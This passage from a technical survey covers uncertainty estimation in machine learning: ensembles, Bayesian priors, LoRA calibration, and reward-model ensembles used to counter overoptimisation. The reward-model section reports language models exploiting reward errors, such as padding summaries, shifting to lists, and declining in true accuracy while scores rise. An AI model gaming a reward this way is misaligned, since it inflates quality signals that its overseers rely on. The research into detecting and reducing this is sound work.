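A worst-case correction can also come after training. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) enlarges prediction sets by raising the threshold that determines their size. It adds one amount to account for the limited sample and another to account for a possible difference between the calibration data and future data. The second amount equals the largest difference one wants to guard against, so guarding against larger differences requires larger sets.

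Combining a conservative training penalty with a worst-case correction can produce larger prediction sets than the correction alone. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) reports this result for a model trained with a Wasserstein penalty. The sets grew because the penalty increased the model's prediction errors and the correction depends on the largest of them.

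*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) introduces CreDRO, a method that makes the members of an ensemble disagree by training them against worst cases of different severity. Each network trains on a different share of every batch, ranging from the half with the highest losses to the whole batch. For each category, the lowest and highest probabilities across the networks form an interval, and wide intervals indicate high epistemic uncertainty.

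The researchers trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured how often the ensemble was more uncertain about a random image from CIFAR-100, which has different categories, than about a random CIFAR-10 test image. This happened 90.6% of the time with an ordinary ensemble and 91.6% with worst-case training, which rose to 92.5% when they also used the intervals to measure uncertainty. The ECE of the averaged predictions fell from 0.51% to 0.38%.

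CreDRO is designed for future data that differ from the training data, and these experiments used a large training set. Its worst cases only reweight existing examples. They would offer less protection on a small dataset that every network can memorise, because even the hardest half of each batch would then have a loss close to zero.

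## Ensembles and the uncertainty they miss

Ensembles, which raised coverage in Hermans and colleagues' tests, recover some of the epistemic uncertainty that a single network leaves out. The members usually have the same design and training data but start from different random weights. They tend to agree where the data determine the answer and may disagree elsewhere. Where they disagree, their average is more spread out than a typical member's prediction.

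### Splitting the uncertainty in two

For a classifier, the entropy of a prediction $p$ over $K$ categories measures how uncertain it is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k.$$

It is zero for a certain prediction and largest when all categories have equal probability. If $J$ members predict $p_1, \dots, p_J$ and their average is $\bar p$, the entropy of the average splits exactly into two parts:

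$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} H(p_j) + \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \text{KL}(p_j \,\|\, \bar p).$$

The first part is the members' average entropy, which researchers usually interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The second is their disagreement, interpreted as epistemic uncertainty. The disagreement is zero only if all members make the same prediction.

Suppose an ensemble's two members give the first of two categories probabilities of 90% and 50%. The average is 70%, which has an entropy of 0.61. The members' own entropies are 0.33 and 0.69, or 0.51 on average, so the remaining 0.10 is disagreement. The table compares this ensemble with three others.

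| Members' predictions | Average | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 70% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 70% and 70% | 70% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 99% and 1% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

Averaging also improves the log loss. If the first category is correct, the members that gave it 90% and 50% have an average loss of 0.40, while the ensemble has a loss of 0.36. If the second is correct, the members' average loss is 1.50 and the ensemble's is 1.20. The ensemble's log loss is never higher than its members' average, whichever category is correct.

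### Mistakes that all members share

Disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty well only if the members make different mistakes. Suppose $J$ members estimate the same number, each with an error of variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compare the variance of the averaged estimate's error with the members' average squared distance from their mean:

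$$\text{error variance} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right), \qquad \text{disagreement} = \sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho).$$

A higher correlation raises the error and lowers the disagreement. For four members and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the formulas give these values.

| Correlation of errors | Error variance of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
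| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

The middle row is realistic. When Afrin and Shihab combined four models that grade language models' answers, averaging the grades reduced the error only as much as averaging about 1.5 independent graders would, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, the models' disagreement is only half the variance of the ensemble's error.

They also prove that the members' outputs alone cannot reveal the shared error. If every grader scores a certain kind of answer one point too high, the scores are the same as if those answers really were one point better. Only outside evidence about the answers' quality can distinguish the two cases.

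Kahle and Zipoli (2022), in *On the Quality of Uncertainty Estimates from Neural Network Potential Ensembles*, observed shared errors in networks that predict the energies of atoms and the forces on them. In the simplest case, they trained eight networks on ten distances between two atoms and the corresponding energies. Beyond the training distances, the networks all deviated from the true curve in much the same way. The direction of the error depended on the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input. Networks using one common function underestimated the energy at large distances, while those using another overestimated it. When the researchers assigned the functions to units at random, the networks disagreed more and the ensemble's uncertainty matched its errors better.

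Kahle and Zipoli then tested ensembles of eight models on configurations unlike the training data for three materials. If the errors followed a normal distribution with the ensemble's standard deviation, 90% of them would be smaller than 1.64 standard deviations. In the tests, 90% of the errors were smaller than 14 standard deviations for aluminium, 7.7 for water and 1.4 for benzene. An ensemble can therefore be badly overconfident on one problem and well calibrated on another, so they advise checking it against held-out data each time.

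Ensemble members that share part of their training are more alike. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small language models that shared the first phase of training and then continued separately with the data in different orders. They measured disagreement as the reduction in log loss from averaging the members' log probabilities. Disagreement fell as the models shared more training, and a formula fitted to the results predicts that sharing half of the training removes about 63% of the disagreement between fully independent models, while sharing nine tenths removes about 82%. Disagreement fell by a further factor of two to four when members trained only LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and left the shared model fixed.

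These results matter for fine-tuning on scarce data, where ensemble members usually start from the same pretrained model. They learn the task separately, but they are likely to share any mistake that comes from pretraining.

### The epistemic uncertainty hole

If disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, it should be highest when training data are scarcest. Fellaji and Pennerath's *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (2024) tested this with ten copies of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. Above about 1,000 training images, disagreement on test images fell as the training set grew, as expected. Below 1,000, the trend reversed, and the networks disagreed less when they had fewer training images. On the smallest subsets, disagreement was about the same for correctly and incorrectly classified images, so it did not help identify mistakes.

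Theory also suggests that larger networks should disagree more, because they can fit the same data in more ways. In linear regression with $k$ uncorrelated inputs and $n$ examples, the average epistemic variance is about

$$\frac{k}{1/\sigma_0^2 + n/\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\sigma_0^2$ the prior variance of each coefficient. It rises with the number of inputs and falls with the number of examples.

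Fellaji and Pennerath varied the size of simpler networks with two hidden layers and often found the opposite. On handwritten digits, larger networks disagreed less. On CIFAR-10, disagreement was low for large networks trained on few images, where the researchers expected it to peak. They named this region the epistemic uncertainty hole. They found a similar hole with Monte Carlo dropout, which gets varied predictions from one network by randomly switching off some of its units.

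Inside the hole, the networks disagreed more about CIFAR-10 test images than about photographs of house numbers, which fit none of the CIFAR-10 categories. Using disagreement to detect unfamiliar images therefore worked worse than guessing. The researchers could not explain why the same happened with small networks trained on many images.

Low disagreement does not by itself make an ensemble overconfident. If two members both give a probability of 50%, they agree perfectly, but their average is as uncertain as a prediction can be. Misleadingly low disagreement is mainly a problem for people who use disagreement alone, such as when deciding which examples to label next.

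### Why disagreement may collapse

In a follow-up study, *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem is not caused by how disagreement is measured. They consider an ideal ensemble that includes every possible setting of the weights in proportion to its plausibility given the data. They prove that a new example reduces this ensemble's disagreement, on average, by the amount of information the new label provides about the outcome to be predicted, which is never negative.

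They conclude that real ensembles must approximate the ideal one poorly, because training ends at a partly random solution. But the theorem allows another explanation, because it averages over labels that are plausible under the model. Real labels could still increase disagreement if they fit the model's initial assumptions badly.

Regularisation may also contribute. When data are scarce, the networks' outputs depend heavily on the penalties in the loss, and common penalties do not encourage members to differ. Label smoothing, for example, pulls every member towards equal class probabilities. In the experiments, combining it with Monte Carlo dropout broke the expected relationship between uncertainty and data size more often than any other method. Fellaji and colleagues say the exact cause remains unknown, including why disagreement falls as networks grow.

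Some of the fall in disagreement with network size may reflect a real drop in error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that in several families of large language models, a tenfold increase in parameters reduced disagreement by about 24% to 37%. The estimated error that remained after averaging fell faster, by about 42% to 53%, so disagreement accounted for a larger share of the total even as the total fell. The estimate of remaining error depends on how much of the log loss no model could remove, which is uncertain. These models also had plenty of data, so the result does not explain the hole in small datasets.

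### Training each member to favour a different category

Fellaji and colleagues designed the conflictual loss to restore the missing disagreement. They train one network for each category, or several, and give each network a slight bias towards its own category. The loss for a network assigned to category $c$ is

$$L_c(\phi) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \bigl[\log p_\phi(y \mid x) + \lambda \log p_\phi(c \mid x)\bigr],$$

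with $\lambda = 0.05$. The second term has the same effect as adding one fake example of category $c$ for every 20 real ones, with the same inputs as the real examples.

The loss resembles label smoothing, except that each member is biased toward a different category. If a category's true frequency for some input is $\eta$, the best output for that category is $(\eta + \lambda)/(1+\lambda)$ for a member assigned to it and $\eta/(1+\lambda)$ for all other members. Averaged over one member per category, the bias equals that of label smoothing with a strength of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$, or 4.8%, and it does not shrink as data accumulate. The members also disagree slightly even with unlimited data. With ten categories and an input whose category is certain, the disagreement at the optimum is about 0.10.

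The formula only partly explains why disagreement should be high when data are scarce. If ten members had learned only that ten categories are equally common, each would assign 14% probability to its own category and 9.5% to each of the others, and their disagreement would be only about 0.01. Training must therefore amplify the initial bias, and Fellaji and colleagues suspect that larger networks amplify it more.

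The experiments used ensembles of ten networks, each with two hidden layers, trained on 0.5% to 100% of the available training data. For the two sets of photographs, the networks received features from a pretrained image classifier. The table shows how often disagreement among the networks changed in the expected direction from one training-set size to the next.

| Dataset | Falls with more data, ordinary | Falls with more data, conflictual | Rises with network size, ordinary | Rises with network size, conflictual |
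|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 100% | 0% | 96% |
| House numbers | 88% | 97% | 17% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 42% | 98% | 15% | 100% |

Averaged over all sizes, accuracy was slightly higher with the conflictual loss on all three datasets. A version of the expected calibration error (ECE) that covers every category fell from 4.4% to 1.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.5% to 1.6% on house numbers. On handwritten digits it rose from 0.8% to 1.2%, so the ordinary ensemble was better calibrated there even though its members disagreed very little.

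The conflictual ensemble's greater disagreement did not make mistakes easier to find. On house numbers, its disagreement was higher for a randomly chosen misclassified image than for a correctly classified one 78% of the time, compared with 83% for the ordinary ensemble. It was also slightly worse by this measure on the other two datasets. Its disagreement follows the expected trends, but part of it comes from the built-in bias and carries no information about the input.

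Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had a similar problem with a different penalty, meant to increase disagreement between language models. It increased disagreement at every model size but made the individual models worse, which largely cancelled the benefit of averaging. The conflictual loss did not reduce accuracy, but Fellaji and colleagues leave open whether it works for more complex networks or for predicting continuous quantities. It also needs at least one network per category, so 1,000 categories would require at least 1,000 networks.

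### Reward models and the lowest score

Developers use ensembles to counter overconfidence when they train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns from the comparisons to score answers. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, or have it write many answers and select the one with the highest score. Human comparisons are expensive and cover few of the answers a language model could give, so searching for high scores tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. Past some point, further searching keeps raising the score but lowers the true quality.

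One remedy is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores:

$$R(q,a) = \min_j R_j(q,a),$$

where $q$ is the question and $a$ the answer. An answer then needs a high score from every member, so a single member that does not overrate it is enough to prevent an inflated score. A milder rule subtracts a multiple of the members' variance from their mean. The table applies the rules to three answers, subtracting half the variance.

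| Scores from five members | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, −1 | 2.2 | −1 | 0.9 |
| 1.5 from all five | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 from all five | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean ranks the first answer above the second, and the two pessimistic rules reverse that order. If the third answer is bad and all five ensemble members overrate it, none of these rules helps.

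Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) first studied this approach for language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, with encouraging results. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained five much smaller ones on its preferences, flipping a quarter of the labels in some experiments. They then used the smaller models to select the best of up to 12,500 answers. With flipped labels, selecting by the mean score eventually produced worse answers as the number of candidates grew, but selecting by the lowest score or with the variance penalty did not. With reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced the decline in quality, but preventing it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the quality of the answers.

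Two months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reported more mixed results with human comparisons. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, so that they could compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared pretraining. In a summarisation task, they selected the best of many summaries and measured how often a larger reward model preferred it to one from the original model. The rate was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining and 90% with separate pretraining. These ensembles averaged their members' scores. Using the lowest score instead was generally worse, though slightly better with smaller reward models on this task.

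Reward models that were pretrained separately still shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers in list form rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the human comparison data. Summaries doubled in length when rewarded for quality, and lost numbers and detail when rewarded for factual accuracy. Every reward model in the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the language model's answers far from the human comparison data, and that the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction there, much as Kahle and Zipoli's networks did.

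### Pessimistic scoring since 2025

Later work clarified what the different rules assume. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from a distributionally robust problem, in which an adversary may shift probability towards the lower scores but pays a price measured by KL divergence. The resulting score is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\left(\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{-R_j/\beta}\right).$$

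A very large $\beta$ penalizes shifting heavily and gives the mean, while a $\beta$ close to zero gives the lowest score. For the scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1, the formula gives 2.1 at $\beta = 10$, 0.5 at $\beta = 1$ and −0.8 at $\beta = 0.1$. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. This reduced formula can be too pessimistic for other distributions. In this example, it would give −10.6 at $\beta = 0.1$, far below any member's score.

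Hahami and colleagues consider using the ensemble's lowest score appropriate when the reward model could be arbitrarily wrong, but this rule ignores the other members' scores. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) adapts the rule to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Its ensemble members learn from different subsets of the data.

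In practice, the choice of rule may matter less than how different the members are. Afrin and Shihab used five graders from three model families to select one of 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. Ranking answers by their lowest score gave a correct answer for 10.8% of the problems, compared with 10.0% for the mean, and none of the other rules they tried was clearly better than the mean. Correct answers were rare and there were only 120 problems, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage.

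Ensembles are less diverse when their members share most of their weights. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models share one frozen language model and differ only in their final layer, so the ensemble has only 20,480 adjustable weights in total. But more varied ensembles can also fail. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a language model on the average judgement of four models from different developers. The trained model's accuracy on mathematics problems first improved and then declined, while the average judgement kept rising.

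*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative training on fixed data, which keeps a language model closer to its original version, can make the model exploit reward errors more during later reinforcement learning, when it produces answers unlike those data.

Disagreement still helps identify which predictions are likely to be wrong. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained five models on separate sets of comparisons to predict which of two answers is better, with a language model providing the correct labels. The ensemble was right on 92.0% of the tenth of comparisons where its members disagreed least and 59.4% of the tenth where they disagreed most. They then trained two language models to produce pairs of answers, one of them with the aim of making the ensemble disagree. A threshold on disagreement flagged about a third of these pairs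 but missed 51% of those the ensemble judged wrongly.

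## Bayesian training with priors over network weights

A Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over a whole distribution of weights, rather than over the few sets of weights that training reached in an ensemble. When data are scarce, those few sets may all give the same wrong answer. The Bayesian network starts from a prior, which expresses how plausible each set of weights is before training. The data then shift probability towards the weights that fit them. With few data, the predictions stay close to those of the prior, so the choice of prior largely determines how cautious the predictions are.

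In the earlier coin example, a model fitted to three heads in three tosses gave heads a probability of 1. A Bayesian model can instead start from a uniform prior, which treats every probability of heads as equally plausible, and average over these probabilities, weighting each by how likely it makes the observed tosses. This gives heads a probability of 4/5, or 80%, after three heads in three tosses, and 31/32, or about 97%, after 30 heads in 30 tosses.

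### How data outweigh the prior

For neural posterior estimation (NPE), let $p(\phi)$ be the prior over weights and $D$ the $N$ training pairs. Bayes' rule gives the posterior over weights,

$$p(\phi \mid D) \propto p(\phi)\prod_{i=1}^{N} q_\phi(\theta_i \mid x_i),$$

and the estimate for a new observation is the average over plausible weights described earlier. In practice, the average uses $M$ sets of weights $\phi_j$ drawn at random:

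$$\hat p(\theta \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} q_{\phi_j}(\theta \mid x).$$

Nobody can compute $p(\phi \mid D)$ exactly for a large network. Variational inference replaces it with a simpler distribution $Q(\phi)$, often an independent bell curve for each weight. Training adjusts the mean and standard deviation of every bell curve to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim Q}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log q_\phi(\theta_i \mid x_i)\right] - T\;\text{KL}\bigl(Q(\phi)\,\|\,p(\phi)\bigr).$$

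The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second penalizes moving away from the prior. The temperature $T$ sets the strength of this penalty, and $T = 1$ gives the standard Bayesian objective.

The first term grows with the number of examples, while the penalty for a given move away from the prior stays the same. Suppose that learning to use the observations raises the log density of the true parameters by 2 per simulation, but requires weights whose KL divergence from the prior is 1,000. At $T = 1$, the gain exceeds the penalty only with more than 500 simulations. With fewer, staying near the prior gives a better value of the objective. At $T = 0.01$, the gain exceeds the penalty with more than five. In a real network the change is gradual, but the prior's influence still fades as data accumulate. Label smoothing, by contrast, limits confidence equally for small and large datasets.

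### Why an ordinary prior on weights is miscalibrated

In *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks*, Delaunoy and colleagues argue that the usual priors are unsuitable for simulation-based inference. A common prior draws each weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. Networks with weights drawn this way produce posteriors unrelated to the simulator, and averaging those posteriors does not generally give correct coverage.

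Suppose the simulator's prior, $p(\theta)$, is a bell curve with standard deviation 10, and the average over random networks is a bell curve with the same centre but standard deviation 1. Its 95% region extends 1.96 on either side of the centre and contains the true parameter only about 16% of the time. The estimate is therefore overconfident before training, and there is no reason to expect a few simulations to correct it. On the random-points problem, none of the several values of $\sigma$ tried gave correct coverage before training.

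### A prior centred on the simulator's prior

The simulator's prior $p(\theta)$ has perfect coverage, so one solution aims for a distribution over networks whose average prediction, before any data arrive, is $p(\theta)$ for every observation.

Delaunoy and colleagues define the prior distribution over functions first and then over weights. Let $f(\theta, x)$ be a function that returns a posterior density for each parameter value and observation. A Gaussian process is a distribution over such functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. Its mean function $\mu$ gives the average value at each input, and its kernel gives the spread of the values and their correlations across inputs. Delaunoy and colleagues set $\mu(\theta, x) = p(\theta)$.

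The proof of calibration takes one line. The average of a normally distributed value is its mean, so

$$\hat p(\theta \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(\theta,x)\bigr] = \mu(\theta,x) = p(\theta).$$

The averaged estimate is the simulator's prior, whose coverage is exact at every level. This holds for any kernel.

The kernel lets individual functions depart from $p(\theta)$. Without these departures, the coverage would be the same, but no amount of data could change the estimate. In the experiments, where the simulator's prior was uniform, the standard deviation of the departures was half the prior density, and departures were strongly correlated only between inputs whose parameters and observations were both similar. A scientist who knows that the posterior is periodic could choose a kernel that favours periodic functions.

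The proof covers only the state before training. Once data have shifted the weights, no theorem guarantees correct coverage.

### From functions to weights

A network needs a prior over weights, not over functions. Delaunoy and colleagues give each weight its own bell curve and adjust all the means and standard deviations until random networks behave like draws from the Gaussian process. Each step of this adjustment works as follows:

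1. Draw a set of parameter values and observations uniformly from the ranges they can take.
2. Draw networks from the current prior over weights and compute the densities they give at those points.
3. Estimate how the KL divergence between these densities and the Gaussian process changes with the means and standard deviations, and move them in the direction that reduces it.

If the ranges are known in advance, this takes no simulations, so the whole simulation budget can be used for training. On the random-points problem, the resulting prior had nearly perfect coverage.

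A Gaussian process also includes functions that are not valid densities, because they are negative somewhere or do not integrate to 1. This causes no trouble, because the networks produce only valid densities, and functions that no network produces do not affect the KL divergence in step 3.

### Results with about ten simulations

The researchers tested Bayesian versions of NPE and neural ratio estimation (NRE) on the random points, Two Moons, Lotka–Volterra and the epidemic on a grid. For each prediction, they averaged the outputs of 100 networks drawn from $Q$, and they took the median of three training runs. With $T = 1$, they report conservative posteriors from as few as about ten simulations.

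Delaunoy describes the same comparison more cautiously in his thesis. The area between the coverage curve and the stated level was positive or only slightly negative, so some posteriors were slightly overconfident. He still considers the method significantly more reliable than the alternatives, which included balancing and ensembles of five networks.

With very large simulation budgets, the Bayesian networks gave the true parameters about the same log density as ordinary NPE, but the thesis estimates that they can take a few orders of magnitude more simulations to reach a given log density at $T = 1$. Bayesian NRE was more conservative than Bayesian NPE and less informative at the same budget.

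Setting $T = 0.01$ recovered much of the lost informativeness but sometimes made the posteriors overconfident. For one observation of the random points, ordinary NPE trained on few simulations excluded most of the region that was plausible under networks trained on many. The Bayesian network with $T = 1$ gave a wide region that narrowed slowly as the number of simulations grew. With $T = 0.01$, the region narrowed sooner and excluded some plausible values, but fewer than ordinary NPE did.

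The choice of prior still mattered after training. An ordinary normal prior performed nearly as well as the specially designed one only when $\sigma$ was carefully tuned. Other values of $\sigma$ gave poor calibration at small budgets or prevented the network from learning.

Unlike balancing, which had raised only aleatoric uncertainty, the Bayesian networks also represented epistemic uncertainty, as ensembles do. At $T = 1$, however, epistemic uncertainty was low at the smallest budgets, rose as the budget grew, and then fell again.

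This resembles the epistemic uncertainty hole that Fellaji and Pennerath found in ensembles, but it is harmless here. With almost no data, nearly every network drawn from $Q$ returns something close to the simulator's prior, so the networks' predictions are similar but still allow almost any parameter value. The predictions start to differ once there are enough data to move them away from the prior, and they converge as more data are added. At $T = 0.01$, the predictions move away from the prior with less data, so the epistemic part was higher at small budgets.

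### The cosmology test

The method's most realistic test used 2,000 of the Quijote simulations, 1,800 for training and 200 for testing. The task was to infer the density of matter in the universe and $\sigma_8$, which measures how strongly that density varies from place to place. The data were a summary of how galaxies cluster, measured at 24 distances.

At $T = 1$, the Bayesian network's predictions were too poor to be useful, so the researchers used $T = 0.01$. A single ordinary network was overconfident when it had few training simulations. The Bayesian network was conservative and gave the true parameters a higher log density. It produced informative and well-calibrated posteriors with only a few hundred simulations.

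The Bayesian networks improved log density even though they had learned more slowly on the artificial problems. As with the coverage penalty, the gain probably arose because the ordinary network overfitted badly.

With 200 test simulations, a measured coverage of 95% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the test could miss slight overconfidence. The comparison was only with a single network, and an ensemble might have closed part of the gap. The success also depended on the temperature that had sometimes led to overconfidence on the other problems.

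### Placing uncertainty on low-rank adapters

Fine-tuning a language model on a small dataset poses a similar problem, but the network is far larger. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of weights to train by keeping each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and training only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product $BA$ is added to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training about 66,000 weights instead of 17 million.

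A Bayesian method then needs a distribution over only these added weights. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, introduced Laplace-LoRA, which leaves fine-tuning unchanged and adds the uncertainty afterwards. It places a bell curve around the fine-tuned weights. The curve is wide in directions where changing the weights hardly affects the training loss and narrow where the loss rises steeply. To make predictions, the method treats the network's scores as linear in the weights near the fine-tuned values. Each score then follows a bell curve too, with variance

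$$g(x)^\top \Sigma\, g(x),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights and $g(x)$ is the gradient of the score with respect to them. Averaging the resulting probabilities gives the prediction.

In a question with two possible answers, a score of 4 corresponds to a confidence of 98%. Averaging over the uncertainty in the score lowers the confidence to about 87% if the standard deviation is 3, but leaves it at about 98% if the standard deviation is 0.5. Laplace-LoRA can therefore lower the confidence on an unfamiliar question while leaving it high on a familiar one. Temperature scaling cannot do this when both questions have the same score.

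Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *BLoB* that adding uncertainty after fine-tuning is limiting because the weights are already fixed. Their method learns a mean and a standard deviation for every entry of $A$ during fine-tuning, using a variational objective like the one above. It learns only a single value for each entry of $B$. $B$ starts at zero so that fine-tuning begins from the pretrained model, and random noise in both matrices would make early training unstable. Omitting standard deviations for $B$ also halves the extra memory.

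The prior in BLoB centres the full weight matrix on the pretrained weights $W_0$. With few data, the model therefore stays close to the pretrained one, much as Delaunoy and colleagues' network stays close to the simulator's prior. This is sensible because large pretrained models are often reasonably well calibrated before fine-tuning.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats both $A$ and $B$ as uncertain, but generates each from a much smaller random matrix, 9 × 9 in most experiments. A normalising flow reshapes the distribution of this small matrix, and a learned linear map then expands the matrix to the size of $A$ or $B$ and adds a little noise. Each random draw gives a different adapter, and the method averages predictions over four draws. It adds about 0.42 million trainable parameters to the 4.48 million of ordinary LoRA.

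### What lies behind the 84% reduction

Lin and colleagues report that Bayesian-LoRA reduces expected calibration error (ECE) by up to 84%. They found this reduction when fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, a 2023 language model, on WinoGrande-S, where the model chooses which of two options fills a gap in a sentence. ECE fell from 30.8% with ordinary, uncorrected LoRA to 4.9% with Bayesian-LoRA.

The table gives results for WinoGrande-S, the smallest of the six datasets compared, and averages over all six. The datasets, which include ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy, each have fewer than 10,000 training questions.

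| Method | Accuracy, WinoGrande-S | ECE, WinoGrande-S | Log loss, WinoGrande-S | Average accuracy | Average ECE | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 68.0% | 30.8% | 2.75 | 75.9% | 18.0% | 1.42 |
| LoRA with temperature scaling | 67.0% | 12.8% | 0.68 | 75.7% | 6.4% | 0.60 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 66.9% | 7.8% | 0.66 | 76.1% | 4.8% | 0.57 |
| BLoB | 69.1% | 9.4% | 0.63 | 77.6% | 5.1% | 0.53 |
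| Bayesian-LoRA | 70.9% | 4.9% | 0.79 | 78.0% | 5.0% | 0.56 |

All four corrections greatly reduce the overconfidence of ordinary LoRA, and the differences between them are much smaller than this reduction. Temperature scaling alone achieves most of the average reduction in ECE. The three Bayesian methods have almost the same average ECE, but the two newer ones are somewhat more accurate than Laplace-LoRA, which does not retrain the model.

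On WinoGrande-S, Bayesian-LoRA has the lowest ECE of the four corrections but also the highest log loss, at 0.79. A model that always gave both options 50% would have a lower log loss, 0.69, so Bayesian-LoRA must be very confident in some of its wrong answers. ECE can miss this because it only compares average confidence with average accuracy within each bin. When Lin and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for this dataset, the log loss fell to 0.55 and the ECE to 2.7%, but they did not tune the other methods in the same way.

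The ECE and log loss that Lin and colleagues give for their baseline, ordinary LoRA, match Yang and colleagues' published figures to the last digit on all six datasets, including the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues selected the version of the model with the best accuracy on held-out questions. Lin and colleagues selected Bayesian-LoRA by held-out log loss and trained it with label smoothing, both of which tend to reduce overconfidence. They state that all methods used the same settings, but if they took the baseline from the earlier study, part of the 84% may come from these differences.

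One of their experiments suggests that this is not the whole explanation. They trained Bayesian-LoRA on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, with its uncertainty almost switched off. The ECE was 9.8%, the same as for ordinary LoRA. The full method lowered ECE to 5.7% and raised accuracy from 77.8% to 81.6%. They do not report this control for WinoGrande-S.

Laplace-LoRA achieved an even larger reduction in one of Yang and colleagues' experiments. They trained on all of WinoGrande-S for 5,000 updates. ECE fell from 31.2% to 2.1% and log loss from 3.15 to 0.60, while accuracy stayed at about 67%. An ensemble of three LoRA models had an ECE of 24.7%. They chose the width of the prior by maximising an estimate of the probability of the training labels, averaged over the prior. This requires no held-out examples, which is an advantage when data are scarce.

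### Newer models and unfamiliar questions

Newer language models tend to be less overconfident after fine-tuning, which leaves less to correct. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on ARC-Challenge, ordinary LoRA reached 90.7% accuracy with an ECE of only 4.3%, compared with an ECE of 26.1% for Llama-2-7B. Bayesian-LoRA lowered Qwen3-14B's ECE to 3.3% and its log loss from 0.43 to 0.27, with the same accuracy. A large percentage reduction in ECE on an older model is therefore a poor guide to how many percentage points it would fall on a current one.

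The gain can still be large on harder tasks. On mathematics problems, Bayesian-LoRA reduced the log loss of Qwen2.5-14B's worked solutions from 2.17 to 0.51, a 76% reduction that is the paper's other headline figure. ECE fell from 12.2% to 5.8%, and accuracy rose from 49.8% to 51.1%.

Lin and colleagues also compared Bayesian-LoRA with training-free Bayesianization, Shi and colleagues' method for adding uncertainty to a finished adapter without further training. With Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge, ECE was 6.5% for the training-free method and 3.2% for Bayesian-LoRA. Accuracy was about 83% for both, and the log losses were close, at 0.53 and 0.50. Lin and colleagues took the training-free figures from that method's own paper, where it started from the average weights that BLoB had learned, so the two adapters were fine-tuned differently.

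Bayesian methods may help most when questions differ from the training data. Lin and colleagues used university and professional exam questions in four fields to test the Llama-2-7B models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA.

| Field | Ordinary LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 34.2% | 16.4% | 14.5% | 12.6% | 11.1% |
| Engineering | 38.4% | 16.1% | 12.8% | 22.3% | 20.4% |
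| Law | 35.2% | 22.7% | 23.9% | 25.3% | 16.5% |
| Health | 34.2% | 17.4% | 17.6% | 16.4% | 12.9% |

Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest ECE in three of the four fields, but in engineering it did worse than temperature scaling. Every method was far less well calibrated in these fields than on OpenBookQA. A prior centred on the pretrained weights makes a model less confident on unfamiliar questions, but here the model was still overconfident.

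### Does a lower temperature still count as Bayesian?

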